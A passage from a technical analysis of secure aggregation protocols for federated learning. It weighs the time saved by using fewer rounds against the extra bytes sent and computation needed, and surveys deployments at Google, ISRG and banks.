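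The case for adapters is weaker when the model has to learn a lot of new material. An earlier comparison cited by Bossy and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on mathematics and code, and that the changes from full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times as high. A higher rank allows larger changes but requires more entries. When Bossy and colleagues tested different ranks without federated learning, accuracy was 51.2% at rank 16 and peaked at 54.2% at rank 256. A rank-256 adapter for the same model has about 396 million entries, or 12% of the model. At rank 1,024, accuracy was 53.0%, and the adapter was almost half the size of the model.

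They also cite a proof that LoRA can closely approximate any transformer of width d if the rank is d/2. At that rank, the two factors of a d × d matrix have d² entries in total, the same as the full matrix, so LoRA does not reduce L.

Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no trained model for a small adapter to adjust. Institutions that pretrain a model together, or fine-tune all of its parameters, produce updates with billions of entries. A shared random selection of 1% would reduce a billion entries to ten million, which Willow's benchmarks cover, but the ResNet-20 results suggest that this could lower accuracy. Reducing each entry to one bit keeps every position, but with 1,024 clients the masked upload for a 70-billion-parameter model would still be 96 GB.

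## When saving a round is worth sending more data

Compression makes rounds matter more, because a shorter update takes less time to send while the server waits just as long for replies. Designers disagree about how much that waiting matters. Ma and colleagues argue that network delay far outweighs the extra computation their design needs. Mehmood and colleagues object that one-shot protocols such as OPA save rounds only by making the cryptography heavier. Both positions fit into one formula:

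total time = rounds × waiting time per round + bytes ÷ bandwidth + computation.

Flamingo and DisAgg each tested a case that favours its own term. Flamingo's longest test updates had 500,000 entries, or about 2 MB, which a phone can send in a second, so waits of ten seconds were bound to make up most of the total time. DisAgg's timing model includes the last two terms but not the first.

### The break-even length

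A single-message design saves some rounds but usually adds some bytes to every entry. It stays faster as long as the seconds it saves exceed the time needed to send the extra bytes, which grows with L. Leaving computation aside, the two are equal at

break-even length = seconds saved × bandwidth ÷ extra bytes per entry.

Suppose phones upload at 2 MB/s, and a single-message design saves three rounds of 30 seconds but adds one byte per entry. The break-even length is 90 · 2,000,000 / 1, or 180 million entries. For institutions with one-second rounds and a bandwidth of 125 MB/s, it is 3 · 125,000,000 / 1, or 375 million entries. The two lengths differ by only about a factor of two because the institutions' rounds are 30 times shorter but their bandwidth is about 60 times higher.

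The next table compares four rounds at 3.25 bytes per entry, as with pairwise masks for 1,024 clients, with one round at 4.25 bytes.

| Entries | Phones, four rounds | Phones, one round | Institutions, four rounds | Institutions, one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 122 s | 32 s | 4.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 10 million | 136 s | 51 s | 4.3 s | 1.3 s |
| 100 million | 283 s | 243 s | 6.6 s | 4.4 s |
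| 1 billion | 1,745 s | 2,155 s | 30 s | 35 s |

For phones with vectors of ten million entries, sending a single message cuts the time by more than half. At a billion entries, it is slower, but only by about a quarter for phones and five seconds for institutions.

### Which assumption matters most

Computation belongs in the calculation too. If the single-message design needs extra computing time for every entry, the break-even length becomes

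seconds saved ÷ (extra bytes per entry ÷ bandwidth + extra computing time per entry).

Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Changed assumption | Phones | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 million | 375 million |
| One round saved instead of three | 60 million | 125 million |
| Waits one-sixth as long | 30 million | 63 million |
| Ten times the bandwidth | 1.8 billion | 3.75 billion |
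| 0.1 extra bytes per entry, as in Willow | 1.8 billion | 3.75 billion |
| 63 extra bytes per entry, as in FedML-HE | 2.9 million | 6 million |
| 2 microseconds of extra computation per entry | 36 million | 1.5 million |
| 278 microseconds of extra computation per entry | 320,000 | 11,000 |

Extra computation lowers the break-even length most, especially for institutions. They can send a byte in 8 nanoseconds, so 2 microseconds of computation takes them as long as sending 250 extra bytes. A phone could send only 4 bytes in that time. OPA's table-based masks would take roughly 2 microseconds at a billion multiplications per second, and the OPA implementation in DisAgg's tests took 278 microseconds. Mehmood and colleagues are therefore right that heavy cryptography can cancel out the gain from fewer rounds, even for fairly short updates.

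But a single message doesn't always require more computation. Willow's clients generate one mask, which takes about 26 nanoseconds per entry. A client that shares pairwise masks with 100 neighbours generates 101, which takes about 160 nanoseconds per entry even with a fast generator. Willow therefore saves about 134 nanoseconds of computation per entry, while a phone needs only 50 to send the extra tenth of a byte per entry that Willow requires. On these figures, which come from different machines, the single message is faster for updates of any size.

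The helpers' rounds also count when working out how many rounds a protocol saves. In the semi-honest versions, Willow takes three rounds and the original pairwise-mask protocol takes four. If the helpers are phones that take 30 seconds to answer, Willow saves 30 seconds, not 90. If they are servers that answer within a second, it saves 88 seconds. Committees also tend to answer faster than large groups of clients. Ma and colleagues point out that Flamingo's server can continue once a third of its helpers have replied, whereas SecAgg+'s server has to wait for the vast majority of clients.

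### How long a round takes

Bonawitz and colleagues ran their protocol between distant data centres, using vectors of 100,000 entries of 62 bits each. The average time per client rose from 13.2 seconds with 500 clients to 23.5 seconds with 1,000. In a separate test without a network and with shorter entries, clients spent only 0.85 and 1.7 seconds computing, respectively. Sending the data cannot explain the increase either, because each client's total traffic rose only from 0.95 MB to 1.15 MB.

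If all time beyond the client's own computation counts as waiting, clients waited about 3 seconds in each of the four rounds with 500 clients and more than 5 with 1,000. This probably overstates the waiting somewhat, since longer entries take longer to mask and the clients were competing for processors. The times also had standard deviations of more than six seconds. Still, the waiting time per round evidently depends on the number of clients, because the server waits for the slowest replies and a larger group is more likely to include very slow ones. Phones on mobile networks would presumably be slower than these data centres.

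An operator can set a shorter deadline, but this may not save much time. When Ma and colleagues reduced the wait from 10 seconds to 5, more clients missed the deadline and the server had more masks to reconstruct, so the total time stayed about the same.

Waits can also be far longer than any in the table. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that collects statistics from nearly 100 million Android phones. To spare the battery, each phone runs a background job at most twice a day, and phones spread their reports over 14 to 16 hours. The system had received about 85% of the data after 16 hours, 90% after 24 and 96% after four days. If phones had to answer further messages on this schedule, a round would take about 15 hours. Saving three rounds would then be worth sending one extra byte per entry for updates of up to 300 billion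 entries.

The same system sends more data to save rounds when it computes a median. Its developers first used a binary search, repeatedly asking phones how many values fell below a certain point. This took 8 to 12 successive queries, which was slow and caused synchronisation problems. They now ask each phone once for a set of histograms, the finest with 4,096 intervals. At four bytes per interval, the whole set is about 33 KB, which a phone can send in less than 20 milliseconds.

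When Meta trained models synchronously on phones, each iteration took as long as the slowest phone. Letting phones contribute at different times made training five times as fast.

### Clients lost along the way

The formula does not account for the additional clients that may drop out during a slower aggregation. If 5% of the remaining clients drop out in each of four rounds, 81% (0.95^4) are left at the end. With pairwise masks, the sum includes the input of every client that lasts through the third round, which is 86% of the inputs. A single-message design would include 95%.

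Losing clients can also make the aggregation fail. To protect against a malicious server that colludes with just under a third of the clients, the protocol needs more than two-thirds of them to stay until the end. In the five-round version, losing 5% of the remaining clients per round leaves 77%, which is enough, but losing 8% per round leaves 66%, so the server gets no sum.

Gathering clients makes this worse. In the example from Bell-Clark and colleagues, 10,000 clients arrive at ten per second, so even a single-message design needs over 15 minutes to collect all the uploads, but each client can leave after uploading. If phones stay available for ten minutes on average and leave at a constant rate, only about 6,000 are online at any time, so the server could never bring 10,000 together for a protocol with several rounds.

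Long uploads cause dropouts too. Under the same assumption, a phone sending 3.25 bytes per entry at 2 MB/s has a 97% chance of finishing an upload of ten million entries. An upload of a billion entries takes 27 minutes, and only 7% of phones would finish it. With one more byte per entry, that upload takes 35 minutes and 3% would finish. Three extra rounds of 30 seconds each would lose 14% of phones, whatever the length of the update. Dropout depends on how long a phone has to stay connected, so the break-even length for keeping the most clients is again 180 million entries. Resumable uploads would help in both designs, but only if the server can wait for the phones to return.

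Ma and colleagues argue that every additional exchange filters out weak devices, which biases the model towards people with powerful, well-connected phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of such losses when Google trained a Japanese language model for its Gboard keyboard on users' phones. Over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but the server never gave 20.5 million of them any work. Of the 15 million that received work, 8.5 million contributed and 6.5 million (43%) never finished any.

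Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, were more likely to take part. Phones dropped out over the whole process, including training on the phone, so these losses cannot be used to determine how many phones a shorter aggregation protocol would have kept.

### What operators chose for phones

Google has since moved this training into trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. Each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once, and a program inside the TEEs then runs every training iteration. The server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Phones rarely failed to finish, because preparing an upload takes much less work than training a model.

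Google's old system needed 38 days for 3,000 iterations, or about 18 minutes each. Cutting three 30-second rounds would have shortened an iteration by only 8%. A single upload for the whole training run saves much more time, because the server no longer has to gather 6,500 phones for every iteration. Google made this change even though, according to Daly and colleagues, it had already deployed both Willow and the older pairwise-mask protocol. In another test, an English model took three weeks to train instead of two months.

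Daly and colleagues give several reasons for the move. Training on phones limited the size of the models, and the phones were hard to synchronise because their availability was unpredictable. The new system also lets outsiders check which programs may process the data. But so far it has only trained models with up to 10 million parameters. Larger models may need graphics processors inside the TEEs and faster communication between the machines.

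TEEs do well in the formula because they save rounds without adding bytes. Clients use ordinary encryption, which needs no extra room for overflow, so a 16-bit entry still takes about 16 bits. But users have to trust the hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) warns that researchers regularly find side channels (indirect leaks, such as patterns of memory use) that can defeat a TEE's protection.

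Gascón and Raykova, who also worked on Willow, describe a Google system that combines both approaches. It will measure how well SafetyCore, an Android service that warns users about unwanted content, works on people's phones. Each phone sends a single message under a lattice-based protocol, and small committees of phones help decrypt the sum. The server's part runs inside a TEE, but individual values stay encrypted even there. They say they chose a single message because Google's earlier protocols required phones to stay online for several rounds, which limited the protocols' use.

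Two servers can achieve the same without special hardware. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) describes Divvi Up, a service that the non-profit ISRG runs for Firefox and other applications. It works like Prio and has processed more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, with more than 450 million in its busiest weeks. A client can prepare a report in less than a millisecond. Jones and Geoghegan say the hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation to run the second server, a role ISRG now offers to fill.

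Transparency was a motive as well as speed. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* emphasises that TEEs make all the privacy-relevant software on the server open to inspection. A pairwise-mask protocol cannot offer this by itself, since users cannot check what the server does with the sum.

None of these organisations chose a protocol with several client rounds for its new system, which supports Ma and colleagues' view of the drawbacks of waiting when clients are phones. But apart from Gboard's training data, the messages are mostly counts and histograms, which are far shorter than the break-even length, so these choices provide no evidence about updates with hundreds of millions of entries.

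### Why rounds matter less to institutions

For institutions, cutting three rounds may save only three seconds. If the three clients that fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on medical questions split the work evenly, each trained for about 20 minutes per iteration, and three seconds would be 0.25% of that time. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks training a small neural network, whose accuracy levelled off after three to five iterations. Even ten iterations with four one-second rounds each would mean only 40 seconds of waiting. They left secure aggregation to follow-up work.

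A single-message protocol can be slightly slower for a small group. With ten institutions, a pairwise-mask client generates only ten masks. This takes about 12 nanoseconds per entry with a fast generator, roughly half as long as generating Willow's single mask. If Willow saved three one-second rounds, it would be faster only up to about 200 million entries. At a billion entries it would be about 11 seconds slower, which hardly matters after a long training run.

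Institutions can therefore choose a design for other reasons, such as whom they trust and how much computation they can handle. *Private Computation Space* (2026), on federated learning for agriculture, chose TEEs because of the computation that multi-party cryptographic protocols require. Google Cloud describes a fraud-detection platform for banks in which the aggregation server runs inside a TEE. Swift, the interbank messaging network, tested federated fraud detection with ANZ, BNY, Intesa Sanpaolo and Google Cloud. When the aggregation server runs inside a TEE, each bank sends one update per iteration and the TEE adds them up, so the banks need neither masks nor helpers.

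Drug companies have also trained models together. Apheris, which provides software for such projects, reports that five of them fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, and that the updates were "aggregated in a privacy-preserving manner". That phrase could describe several of the designs. Apheris says the project took less than ten weeks from the first federated training run to the final model. Even if there had been a thousand aggregations, saving three seconds on each would have shortened the project by only 50 minutes.

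For institutions, extra bytes can add more time than extra rounds. With FedML-HE's parameters, which add 63 bytes per entry, an update with a billion entries would take more than eight minutes longer to send than a masked one.
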